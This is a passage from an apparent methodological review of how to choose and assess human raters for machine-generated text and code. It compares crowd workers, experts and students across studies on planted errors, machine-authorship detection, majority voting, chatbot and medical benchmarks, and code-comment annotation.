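Their panel only roughly matches that audience, however. The researchers selected people by education, country of birth and record on Prolific, not by what they read. The person who disliked Wallace's long sentences probably wouldn't buy his novels. People who had bought books by the imitated authors would be a better panel for the market question, and the researchers would need to tell them which text came from a machine, since buyers may care.

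Expertise has a different role here than in translation, where a translator can identify a missing word as an error whatever the audience prefers. Most of the trained readers' objections concern voice, imagery and restraint, and readers can hold different standards for these without being wrong about a fact. Trained readers are therefore the better choice for judging literary craft, but the intended audience is better for predicting what people will enjoy or buy.

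A study that uses both trained writers and general readers should report their judgments separately. Combining all 22 readers for each prompted pair would show about a 53% preference for the AI text on writing quality. That looks like near indifference, even though the trained writers chose the human text almost three-quarters of the time.

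## Tests with known answers: planted errors and machine authorship

When trained writers and general readers prefer different stories, nobody can show that either group is wrong. Other rating tasks have a right answer that researchers know in advance, because they planted an error in the text or know whether a machine wrote it. They can then measure each rater's *accuracy*, the share of answers that are correct, instead of relying on how well raters agree.

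### Errors planted in summaries

Krishna and colleagues used planted errors to screen raters for their study of long summaries, which covered science fiction stories that average about 5,000 words. They highlighted a clause in a summary and asked whether the story supported it. They had altered half of the clauses by adding a negation or swapping a name, so someone who guessed would score about 50%.

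Workers on Mechanical Turk, all with the platform's "Master's" qualification and an approval rate of at least 90%, scored 62%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%, with a kappa of 0.71. Nine freelancers took the test, and the six who scored at least 85% were hired. In a later experiment with 50 altered and 50 unaltered clauses, raters scored 93%, and highlighting the relevant passages of the story didn't improve their score.

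The more accurate group of raters also agreed with each other more, as we would expect. If two raters each have accuracy p and make mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². With two equally common labels, kappa is then (2p − 1)², which is 0.06 at 62% accuracy and 0.64 at 90%. Both observed kappas are somewhat higher, which suggests that the raters in each group tended to make the same mistakes.

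The crowd workers' labels were wrong more than a third of the time, but the test doesn't show why. Checking a clause properly means reading a long story, which workers paid by the task have a reason to skip, whereas the freelancers earned about $15 an hour and were competing for more work. The planted errors were fairly crude, so the 90% figure may overstate how many of a model's own, subtler errors the freelancers would catch.

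### Flaws planted in code

There is less evidence for code. Researchers often plant bugs in code and ask people to review it, but usually to test a tool or procedure rather than to compare kinds of reviewer. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists several such experiments, including one in which 57 practitioners and 28 students looked for bugs with or without seeing earlier reviewers' comments.

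*Less is More* (2022) comes closer to comparing reviewers by experience. Its 150 developers reviewed code with planted security flaws, and the researchers checked whether the developers' background, knowledge and habits predicted who found them. The only significant effect was for one flaw, which developers were more likely to find if they said they considered security when writing their own code. The lack of other effects is weak evidence that the other variables don't matter, since the experiment was mainly meant to test checklists.

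Reviewers may also miss a flaw that they are able to recognise. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), developers reviewed a code change containing a security flaw and an ordinary bug, and those who missed the security flaw could then look for it again. According to the summary in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), developers often missed a well-known and easily detected flaw, but many found it once they knew it was there. Asking raters about the general quality of code may therefore reveal little about its security, even if they are competent to judge it.

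In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, a study of 917 students in an introductory course, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) found that students can repair planted bugs in code written by a language model. But the students knew that the code was likely to contain mistakes and could see which tests it failed, advantages that a rater who only reads the code doesn't have.

### Untrained readers and machine authorship

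Researchers can also ask raters whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave 780 Mechanical Turk workers five passages each, drawn from stories, local news and recipes. Each passage was a little over 100 words long. Half the workers compared human writing with text from GPT-2, and the other half with text from GPT-3, a much stronger model released in 2020.

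The workers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3. The GPT-3 figure comes from 1,950 judgements, so it is a precise estimate, but it shows that the workers couldn't do the task. Even so, workers answered "definitely" human or "definitely" machine about half of the time. Clark and colleagues had chosen the number of workers with a power analysis, which none of the papers in Mei and colleagues' survey did.

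The workers' reasons often contradicted each other. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine. Many underestimated the models, and one thought a machine couldn't write about a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son.

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on another 1,170 workers:

| Training before the GPT-3 task | Accuracy |
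|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% |
| Three practice passages with answers and explanations | 55% |
| Three pairs of human and machine passages, with answers and explanations | 53% |

Only the practice passages made a significant difference overall, and the gain wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, never exceeded 0.11. The group with the highest agreement, workers who read stories after receiving written advice, was right exactly half the time, yet would have looked like the best group if agreement had been the only measure.

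Later studies with newer models have mostly found the same. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants gave human and machine news almost identical scores for how likely a machine was to have written it. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites a study by Richter and Larsson in which readers correctly identified 67% of human texts but as few as 32% of machine texts. Readers who called about two-thirds of all texts human, regardless of who wrote them, would get the same result, so the gap doesn't mean that they were better at recognising human writing.

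### Five readers who could tell

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, found a small group who were far better at identifying machine-written text. They first hired five freelancers to read 60 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by GPT-4o from the same headlines. Four did little better than chance, but the fifth, who edited machine-written text every day, was almost always right.

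To find more people like the fifth reader, the researchers recruited ten freelancers who had a background in writing or editing, used language models frequently and had edited their output. Each first classified five articles that most of the original readers had got wrong, and five of the ten got at least four right. Those five then read the rest of the 60 articles, and four of them reached the required 90%. The final "experts" were these four and the original high scorer.

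The title overstates the result. Six of the ten recruits with the right background failed the screening, so frequent use of ChatGPT doesn't make someone an accurate detector. The study shows that some frequent users are very good detectors and that a short test can find them.

The five experts went on to read four more sets of 60 articles, for 300 in all. The later sets used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased GPT-4o text, and OpenAI's o1-pro with and without instructions to sound human. To write those instructions, the researchers paid the experts to describe the clues they relied on and told the model to avoid them. Half of the articles in each set were human, so accuracy follows directly from the two error rates:

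| Reader | Machine articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
| Expert 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| Expert 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| Expert 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 95.7% |
| Expert 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 96.0% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Average of four non-experts (first 60 articles only) | 56.7% | 51.7% | 52.5% |

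The experts averaged 90.7%. Their scores on the first set are somewhat inflated because the researchers used those scores to select them, but they still averaged 89.7% on the other 240 articles. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article, which o1-pro wrote.

Expert 3's low score comes almost entirely from o1-pro. Expert 3 caught at least 87% of the machine articles in each of the first three sets, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, and none after that model was told to sound human. Expert 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. A screening test can therefore go out of date when the models change.

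The gap between Clark and colleagues' workers and these experts reflects more than expertise. The experts read whole articles of about 700 words, earned about $2 for each one and had to explain every answer in a paragraph. They were also looking for the habits of newer chatbots, such as frequent use of the word "testament" and of the names Emily and Sarah for experts in the articles. Comparing the experts with the four non-experts is fairer because both groups did the same task under the same conditions. The non-experts were also confident in their answers, averaging 4.0 out of 5 compared with the experts' 4.4.

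Recent models detect machine-written text about as well as the panel did. When Russell and colleagues asked GPT-4o who had written each article, it caught 71% of the machine articles and almost none of those that o1-pro had written under instructions to sound human. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested recent models on a much larger collection of texts. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate and costs less than three cents per document, while five human readers cost about $14 per article. Hiring people to detect machine text now makes little economic sense, but the experiment by Russell and colleagues is still useful evidence about how to choose raters.

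### What a majority vote adds

The five experts did better together than any of them did alone. Suppose five raters each have accuracy p and make mistakes independently. The majority is right if all five, exactly four or exactly three of them are right:

P = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

The 5 and the 10 count the ways to choose which one or which two raters are wrong. For p = 0.9, the three terms are 0.590, 0.328 and 0.073, which sum to 0.991. Krishna and colleagues' crowd workers were right 62% of the time, and a majority vote of five raters with that accuracy would be right only 72% of the time. It would take about 27 such workers, voting independently, to match one rater who is right 90% of the time.

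If five raters guess, their majority is right 50% of the time, and adding more raters doesn't change that. If each rater is right less than half the time, the majority is right even less often. If readers recognise 32% of machine texts and 67% of human ones, a majority of five would recognise 19% and 80%, because voting amplifies their tendency to call texts human.

All of this assumes independence, and raters often share mistakes. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that on some fraction of the items all five raters give the same answer, which is right with probability p, while on the rest they answer independently. The majority's accuracy is then a weighted average of p and P:

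| Accuracy of one rater | Five independent raters | Same answer on 20% of items | Same answer on 50% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| 62% | 71.7% | 69.7% | 66.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If raters who are each right 90% of the time share answers on a fifth of the items, the majority's error rate triples, from 0.9% to 2.7%. The kappas from Krishna and colleagues' test would fit this model if the freelancers shared answers on about 19% of the clauses and the crowd workers on about 10%. In the worst case, all raters get the same tenth of the items wrong and the rest right. The majority is then right 90% of the time, the same as a single rater, however many raters vote.

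The majority vote of Russell's five experts missed one of the 300 articles. Given each expert's error rates on each set of articles, it would have missed between one and two if their mistakes had been independent. One reason the result came so close is that the experts looked for different things: one noticed the names, another judged whether the quotations sounded natural, and another considered how the article flowed. If all five had trusted contractions and slang as Expert 3 did, the vote would have failed on the last set.

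*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) shows what happens when mistakes overlap more. Raters decided whether "they" in human-written Reddit comments referred to several people, one particular person or nobody in particular. Hartmann wrote the answer key, and a colleague's labels matched it with a kappa of 0.83. The 48 people whom Hartmann counted as having a background in linguistics were right about 70% of the time on average, and their majority was right 86.2% of the time. With roughly a dozen votes per comment, the majority would have been right more than 90% of the time if the mistakes had been independent. Many people labelled words like "everyone" as referring to nobody in particular, although the instructions classed such words as plural. Hartmann concluded that the categories needed revising, so some of these shared "errors" came from the answer key.

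### Practice, credentials and quality

The non-experts in Russell and colleagues' study included a writer with a doctorate or professional degree and an English tutor who also worked as a copywriter and author. Both seemed well qualified to judge prose, but they had rarely or never used a language model and didn't know what its writing looked like. Daily use wasn't enough either, since another non-expert used chatbots every day, but not for writing.

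*LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which peer reviewers in human–computer interaction couldn't identify machine-written abstracts significantly better than chance. In Hartmann's study, crowd workers who claimed expertise in the English language scored 68.5%, and those who didn't scored 69.0%. Seven local students, chosen for their results in linguistics classes, scored 80.8%, but their lead over the crowd workers wasn't statistically significant.

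Relevant practice can therefore matter more than a credential, at least for recognising machine text. The groups are too small to show how often this holds, and Krishna and colleagues' freelancers did well with ordinary professional backgrounds. A short test on items with known answers is a better guide to a rater's ability than a job title or claimed experience, if the test resembles the real task.

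Detecting machine authorship isn't much like judging quality. The mention of an expert called Emily can be a clue to where an article came from, but it doesn't make the article worse. Russell and colleagues' experts also treated small grammatical mistakes as evidence of a human author, though such mistakes aren't a good reason to give an article a higher mark. The experts seldom relied on factual accuracy, so their success doesn't show that they could find false claims.

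Readers can also have clear preferences about texts whose origin they can't identify. The readers in Porter and Machery's study, who preferred ChatGPT's poems, identified the author correctly only 46.6% of the time, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). Someone skilled at detecting machine text might even be a worse judge in a blind comparison, since they may mark a text down just because they recognise it as a machine's. Skill at finding planted errors is a better sign of a good judge, at least of accuracy, because a summary that contradicts its source is worse whoever wrote it.

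## Chatbot answers and professional work: crowd votes and practitioner panels

Crowd workers did badly at rating news summaries and at checking clauses against a long story, but they can match experts on short tasks that need only ordinary knowledge. The best-known evidence comes from *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?* (2008), in which Snow, O'Connor and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to repeat five labelling tasks that experts had already done, such as rating the emotion in a news headline or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For the headlines, the average rating from about four workers agreed with the experts' ratings as closely as a single expert's did.

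Four workers can replace an expert in judging whether a headline is sad, because almost everyone can tell and averaging cancels out individual workers' odd readings. Averaging more workers would barely have improved the ratings from SummEval's crowd.

### Public votes on chatbots

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced two ways of comparing chatbots. MT-Bench is a fixed set of 80 questions with follow-ups. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The 58 "expert-level" raters for MT-Bench were mostly graduate students. With ties excluded, two raters chose the same answer 81% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with a rater 85% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 63% and 66%.

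A year later, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared the public's votes with those of two experts, who checked the answers with a search engine. The public agreed with each expert 72% to 83% of the time, a little less often than the experts agreed with each other (79% to 90%). However, the sample consisted of contests between GPT-4 Turbo and much weaker models, and when one side usually wins, even inattentive voters will often agree with an expert. The result doesn't show that the public and experts would rank today's leading models alike, because those models may differ in errors that a casual reader wouldn't notice.

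### Paying a crowd to compare search-based answers

Many chatbots now search for documents and write an answer that cites them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) tested whether crowd workers can judge such answers. For each of 65 topics, they used three answers written by people and three by GPT-4o, and showed workers two at a time. Five workers judged each pair on seven questions, such as which answer was easier to follow and which covered more aspects of the topic. The 420 workers came from Prolific, lived in English-speaking countries and had approval rates above 99%.

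The 47,320 judgements cost $3,673 including fees and a pilot study, or about eight cents each. GPT-4o's judgements cost less than half a cent each.

At first the workers agreed poorly, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19. The researchers used a statistical method called MACE to estimate each worker's competence and dropped roughly the lowest quarter, which raised alpha to 0.41. This improvement is partly automatic, because MACE has no answer key and infers competence largely from how well a worker's choices match everyone else's. Removing people who disagree with the rest raises agreement.

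To check the crowd against experts, three of the researchers judged 30 of the pairs on which workers had been most divided, but they barely agreed with one another (alpha = 0.03). Gienapp and colleagues conclude that the texts in these pairs were too similar to separate, which is plausible. But because the experts disagreed, their judgments can't show whether the crowd was right, and the researchers didn't check any of the easier pairs this way.

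The votes themselves are better evidence. On a scale from 1 to 6 derived from the overall preferences, GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.2 and the human answers 2.8, so these workers could tell the sources of the answers apart, which SummEval's crowd could not. Side-by-side comparison probably helped, since alpha was only 0.21 when other workers scored single answers on a four-point scale, even after weak workers had been removed in the same way.

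The researchers left out factual correctness because judging it requires carefully comparing each answer with its sources. The study supports using crowd workers to compare clarity, style and apparent coverage, but it doesn't test whether they would notice that an answer misreports a document.

### Work that takes a professional over an hour to grade

Some machine output is so specialised that lay readers can judge little beyond its appearance. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests models on producing the documents, spreadsheets and slide decks that people in 44 occupations make at work. The professionals in the project needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz.

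Practitioners in the relevant occupation graded the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly by comparing a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model required about 2,000 hours of professional time. Graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they saw a task, and the researchers value that time at $86. By comparison, Gienapp and colleagues paid $2.72 for 35 crowd judgements of a pair.

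Two graders agreed 71% of the time, which would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 if the two outcomes had been equally common and there had been no ties. The graders could sometimes guess where the work came from, because OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok's output occasionally included its name.

When other practitioners reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost to a human, they judged the model's version better in 23% of their ratings. They called it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, including about 3% catastrophic. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". A simple vote doesn't record these differences, so a vote for the human version could reflect anything from slightly neater formatting to a dangerous mistake by the model.

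### Physicians who write the marking scheme

For HealthBench, OpenAI's other benchmark from 2025, physicians wrote rubrics rather than comparing whole answers. Each of the 5,000 health conversations has its own *rubric*, a list of things a good reply should include or avoid. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the physicians' experience covered 60 countries. A language model, GPT-4.1, then decides whether each reply meets each criterion, so every score draws on the physicians' knowledge without requiring them to read every reply.

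This works only if the model applies the criteria as a physician would. To check, 186 of the physicians made 60,896 judgements on whether a reply met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each pairing of a reply with a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these pairings. Since they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, they would have agreed on about 65% of pairings by chance, so the kappa is only about 0.37.

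HealthBench reports that GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' labels of "met" or "not met". For each label, F1 combines the share of the physicians' uses that the model finds with the share of the model's uses that match the physicians'. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. A model that always answered "met" would match 77% of the physicians' labels but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

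Borgohain and Mariathas also attribute 15.8% of the variation in the physicians' judgements to differences between criteria and 2.4% to differences in how strict the physicians are. They interpret the remaining 81.8% as disagreement specific to each case, but part of it must come from physicians agreeing that some replies are better than others. For example, two physicians may both pass a reply that tells a patient to call an ambulance and fail one that doesn't, which adds variation without any disagreement. Based on the 22.5% rate, disagreement makes up about 63% of the variation.

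The conclusion about strictness still holds. Dropping the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing a few harsh or lenient raters would do little to reduce it.

Physicians might disagree slightly less if the conversations were clearer. Where a conversation lacked important context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as in conversations without these problems, but the problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Real medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that a reply should admit it. Physicians weren't measurably more consistent when judging cases in their own specialty, but this was a weak test because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they had rated.

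Later studies still use physicians for the criteria and models for most of the grading. *ClinConsensus* has 2,500 cases in Chinese with 30 criteria each, and uses GPT-5.1 and a smaller model trained under physicians' supervision. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. GPT-4.1 applied 41,180 criteria, and the researchers checked its grading against 6,200 existing judgements by HealthBench's physicians rather than recruiting new ones. Disagreements among the original physicians therefore affect how well anyone can check these later results.

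### Research reports and the meaning of a master's degree

AI agents can also search the web over many steps and write a long report. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 pairs of such reports. For each pair, three of their 16 "expert" raters chose the better report. All the raters had at least a master's degree and had passed a test of 20 practice pairs. The researchers rotated topics among them, so they didn't necessarily know the subject, but they could hand back a pair outside their expertise.

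Two raters agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.43 overall. It was highest for law and regulation (0.50) and science and technology (0.48), and lowest for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). Lv and colleagues attribute the differences to how easily readers can verify claims in each field. Their explanation fits the difference between translation errors and literary taste, but the study didn't test it directly. Educated readers without legal training might also agree on a law report because they all find it well organised.

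Agreement was harder to reach because the researchers had first discarded reports with obvious errors or poor structure and kept the two best for each question. Raters also had to choose one, even if they thought the reports were equally good. The same raters might agree more often when comparing a good report with a bad one than they did on these pairs, where kappa was 0.43.

### Experts, crowds and models on the same conversations

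The practitioner panels above don't show how lay people would have rated the same work. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared experts, crowd workers and LLM judges on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. People wrote all the replies, so the study tests raters rather than chatbots.

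The experts were three of the study's authors: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar whom one of them had trained. They answered 21 questions from four schemes for assessing empathy, three already published by other researchers and one new to the study. Most of the crowd ratings came from earlier studies, with one to eleven workers per conversation. The table gives weighted kappas, which count large disagreements as worse than small ones, for six of the questions. It compares the crowd's and Gemini's scores with the experts' median score.

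| What the question asks about | Two experts (median pair) | Crowd and experts | Gemini 2.5 Pro and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Exploring the person's feelings | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
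| Communicating an understanding of the person's experience | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. (The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 0.20, but its table supports 0.33.) The experts agreed most on things they could point to in the text, such as advice or a question. The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers gave people credit for good intentions.

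The comparison favours Gemini in two ways. Its instructions included the researchers' account of good empathic communication and three example conversations with expert scores, which the crowd workers didn't have. It was also scored against the median of three experts, which is steadier than one expert's score. If we treat 0.58 as the reliability of one expert, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that a fourth expert would reach about 0.68 against the other three combined. Gemini's 0.60 is good, but slightly below that estimate.

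Kumar and colleagues also say that training crowd workers doesn't close the gap with experts, but their table partly contradicts this. The questions about exploring feelings, expressing warmth and communicating understanding come from a dataset whose workers had up to an hour of training. On warmth and understanding, these workers agreed with the experts' median more closely than a typical pair of experts agreed with each other. They fell clearly short only on exploring feelings.

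One dataset had something close to a known answer, because the people who shared their problems had rated the replies themselves. The raters judged how far each reply would make the recipient feel understood, accepted or cared for. The crowd's median kappa with the recipients' ratings was 0.33, and the experts' was only 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that both the recipients and the crowd may have inflated their scores out of politeness. Even so, the experts agreed much more with each other than with the recipients. Experts may be the right judges of whether a reply follows good counselling practice, but this result gives no reason to prefer them for predicting how recipients will respond to it.

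### Does disagreement limit how accurate a model can be?

Lv and colleagues trained a model to write rubrics that predict which report people prefer. It picked the majority's choice in 65.7% of the test pairs. They call the raters' 71.4% agreement a practical upper limit for such a model and conclude that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. But 71.4% is how often two individual raters agree, while the model had to match the majority of three, so the real limit depends on how the disagreements arise.

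Suppose every pair of reports would divide a large group of experts 83% to 17%. Two experts chosen at random would then agree about 71% of the time, but a majority of three would choose the more popular report 92% of the time. A model that always picked the more popular report would therefore match that majority 92% of the time.

Suppose instead that all experts agree on 43% of the pairs, and that on the other 57% each expert's choice is like a coin toss. Two experts again agree about 71% of the time, but no model can do better than guessing on the 57%, so the limit is 43% plus half of 57%, or about 71%.

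Three votes per pair are too few to distinguish these situations, because both would produce unanimous votes on about 57% of the pairs. The model could therefore be near the limit or more than 25 points below it. The 65.7% is also uncertain by about four points in either direction, because the test set had only about 565 pairs. Having 10 or 20 experts judge a small sample of pairs would show whether their votes are usually split about evenly or usually lean one way.

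The same reasoning applies to the common claim that an LLM judge is as good as a person because it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with practitioners 66% of the time, while practitioners agreed with one another 71% of the time. If each practitioner were an imperfect judge of the same underlying quality, a perfect grader could agree with them about 82% of the time. Human agreement is therefore a useful comparison for a model, but not necessarily its upper limit.

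Agreement between models also can't replace agreement with people. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had two people and five models judge whether later astronomy papers had answered research questions, many of them written by language models. The two people agreed with a kappa of only 0.17, while the leading models agreed with each other at 0.60, so a test with only the models would have suggested that the rating categories worked well. Mao concluded that the categories were at fault, since even careful readers couldn't apply them consistently.

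### One label or several views

When experts disagree, researchers can take a majority label or report how the votes split. Suppose three experts compare 100 pairs of documents, and two of them prefer system A every time. A wins 100% of the comparisons by majority label but 67% of the individual votes. Both figures are correct, but the first omits the third of the votes that favored the other system. GDPval's win rates use individual votes and so preserve this information. Most HealthBench cases had only two physicians, so a majority vote couldn't settle a disagreement.

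Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, argue for keeping several expert views. In their study, nine experts, three in language technology and six from the IT industry, scored machine-written business proposals for qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. The researchers then tried to make a small language model imitate each expert separately. After fine-tuning, the model gave exactly the expert's score 22% to 46% of the time, depending on the expert.

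They also tried adjusting the model with a description of each expert's background, and then adding the expert's explanation of how they scored. The explanation made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. The experts may use knowledge they can't easily put into words. However, the experts wrote their explanations after scoring, and a stronger model might have used them better.

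Lin and colleagues interpret disagreement between experts largely as legitimate differences in professional judgement. Some of it probably is, but another of their results suggests that some is noise. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The percentages would fit a sample of just eight scores, so the exact rate means little. Still, if an expert's own score can shift by a point, two experts may also differ by a point without disagreeing about what makes a good proposal.

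Repeat ratings can separate these explanations, as they could for the fiction readers. If the experts' differences are stable, a study should report the split, but if experts often change their minds, averaging more ratings makes sense.

Neither method suits a factual dispute. If two physicians approve a reply and a third objects that it recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, the researchers need to find out whether the third is right, even though the majority approved. Lv and colleagues asked every rater for a short reason for each choice, which lets researchers find and check such objections.

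## Code summaries, commit messages and readability: students and professional programmers

Most participants in software research experiments are students, and critics object that the results may not hold for professional programmers. This debate began long before there was much machine-written code to rate. It also applies to rating panels, but many of the experiments behind it measured how well people write or test software rather than how they score it.

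### The argument about students

In *Using Students as Subjects*, Höst, Regnell and Wohlin (2000) had final-year students and professionals judge how ten factors affect a software project's lead time (how long it takes to complete). The groups' answers differed only slightly, and Höst and colleagues concluded that students can replace professionals under certain conditions.

Salman and colleagues (2015), in *Are students representatives of professionals in software engineering experiments?*, compared code written by university students and by professionals at a company. The experiments were on test-driven development, in which programmers write a test before the code that has to pass it. When the professionals worked in their usual way, they wrote longer but less complex methods (named blocks of code) than the students did. When both groups tried a new approach for the first time, the quality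 of their code was similar. This is weak evidence about raters, since writing code and judging someone else's are different skills.

Falessi, Juristo and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Software Engineering Experts on the Use of Students and Professionals*, review these studies and others, with conflicting results:

| Task | Kind of task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling production | Judging | Undergraduates made costlier and more erratic decisions than managers |
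| Testing software | Doing | Students were more effective than professionals |
| Inspecting software with three reading techniques | Finding faults | Professionals did significantly better |
| Inspecting software with and without "scenarios" | Finding faults | Scenarios helped both groups about equally |

Inspection is the closest of these to rating accuracy, because participants read someone else's work and look for mistakes. In the last row, scenarios (instructions that direct readers to particular kinds of fault) raised the share of faults found from 21% to 38% among professionals and from 35% to 51% among students, a nearly equal improvement. Students found a larger share, but the two groups took part in separate experiments, so the difference may not reflect ability.

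Falessi and colleagues therefore distinguish relative results from absolute ones, and the same distinction applies to ratings. Students who score everything a point too high can still rank two code generators correctly, but their scores won't show how good either one is.

Falessi and colleagues based their position on a discussion among 65 researchers at a 2014 meeting, which they condensed into 14 statements. They hold that neither students nor professionals are better participants in absolute terms. When they surveyed the other attendees, most agreed with most of the statements, but not with those about the drawbacks of professionals.

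The paper drew several replies, which Feldt, Zimmermann and colleagues published together. In one, Dag Sjøberg and Gunnar Bergersen point out that professionals are more skilled on average, but some students are more skilled than some professionals. Small samples of volunteers from the two groups will therefore sometimes look alike by chance. They also object that Höst and colleagues compared opinions rather than performance, which depends more on skill. For someone choosing raters, comparing opinions is an advantage, because raters also give opinions, although judging what delays a project is very different from judging code.

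They are more worried that skill can reverse a result. In one of their experiments, programming in pairs helped junior developers and hindered senior ones. In another group's study, design patterns (standard solutions to common programming problems) mostly hurt students and mostly helped the most experienced professionals. If ratings behave the same way, correcting for students' leniency won't help, because the two groups would rank the systems differently, as trained and general readers did with prompted fiction.

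Experience isn't a very good measure of skill either. Across Sjøberg and Bergersen's own studies, it correlated with performance at around 0.30, so it accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Per Runeson, in another reply, recalls an experiment in which more experienced reviewers found fewer faults. Students also differ from one another. In *Using Students as Experiment Subjects* (2003), first-year students took significantly longer than graduate students on the same kind of programming task. Sjøberg and Bergersen recommend giving participants a short test before the experiment, much as Krishna and colleagues did with planted errors.

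They still want more professionals in experiments. Among 1,752 participants in recent studies from three leading journals, only 139, or 8%, were professionals.

None of these experiments used machine-generated code, and none of the studies covered here reports how students and professionals differ when they rate the same machine-generated code. The study of machine-written assertions may come closest, since many of its raters were professional developers and one could split the results by occupation. The rest of the evidence is indirect, comparing professionals with crowd workers or showing how far students agree with one another.

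### Programmers and crowd workers on the same comments

Eberhart, LeClair and McMillan (2019), in *Automatically Extracting Subroutine Summary Descriptions from Unstructured Comments*, gave professionals and crowd workers the same task. Programmers often include a short summary of a function in the comment above it, mixed with error codes, formatting marks and other notes. The raters read comments, all written by people, and highlighted up to 12 consecutive words that best summarised the function, or nothing if the comment had no summary.

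Five professional programmers, hired through Upwork, each went through 1,000 C or C++ functions. They earned about $30 an hour and took 5.8 hours on average, or about 17 cents per function. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned five cents and didn't need to know any programming. The researchers discarded one professional's answers because too many were plainly wrong, such as highlighting only the word "so".

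For each function, the researchers then picked the answer that best represented each group. The table compares these pooled answers with each other and with individual answers. The alpha is a version of Krippendorff's alpha for highlighted stretches of text.

| Comparison | Word overlap | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| One professional with the professionals' pooled answer | 91% | 0.69 |
| One crowd worker with the crowd's pooled answer | 86% | 0.43 |
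| One crowd worker with the professionals' pooled answer | 80% | 0.35 |
| The crowd's pooled answer with the professionals' pooled answer | 89% | 0.66 |

A single crowd worker was a poor substitute for a professional, but up to five workers together came close. The comparison understates how close, because the professionals' pooled answer was always one of their own, which gave them the advantage of being partly compared with themselves. However, the researchers had used these same functions to spot careless workers, which probably helped the crowd a little.

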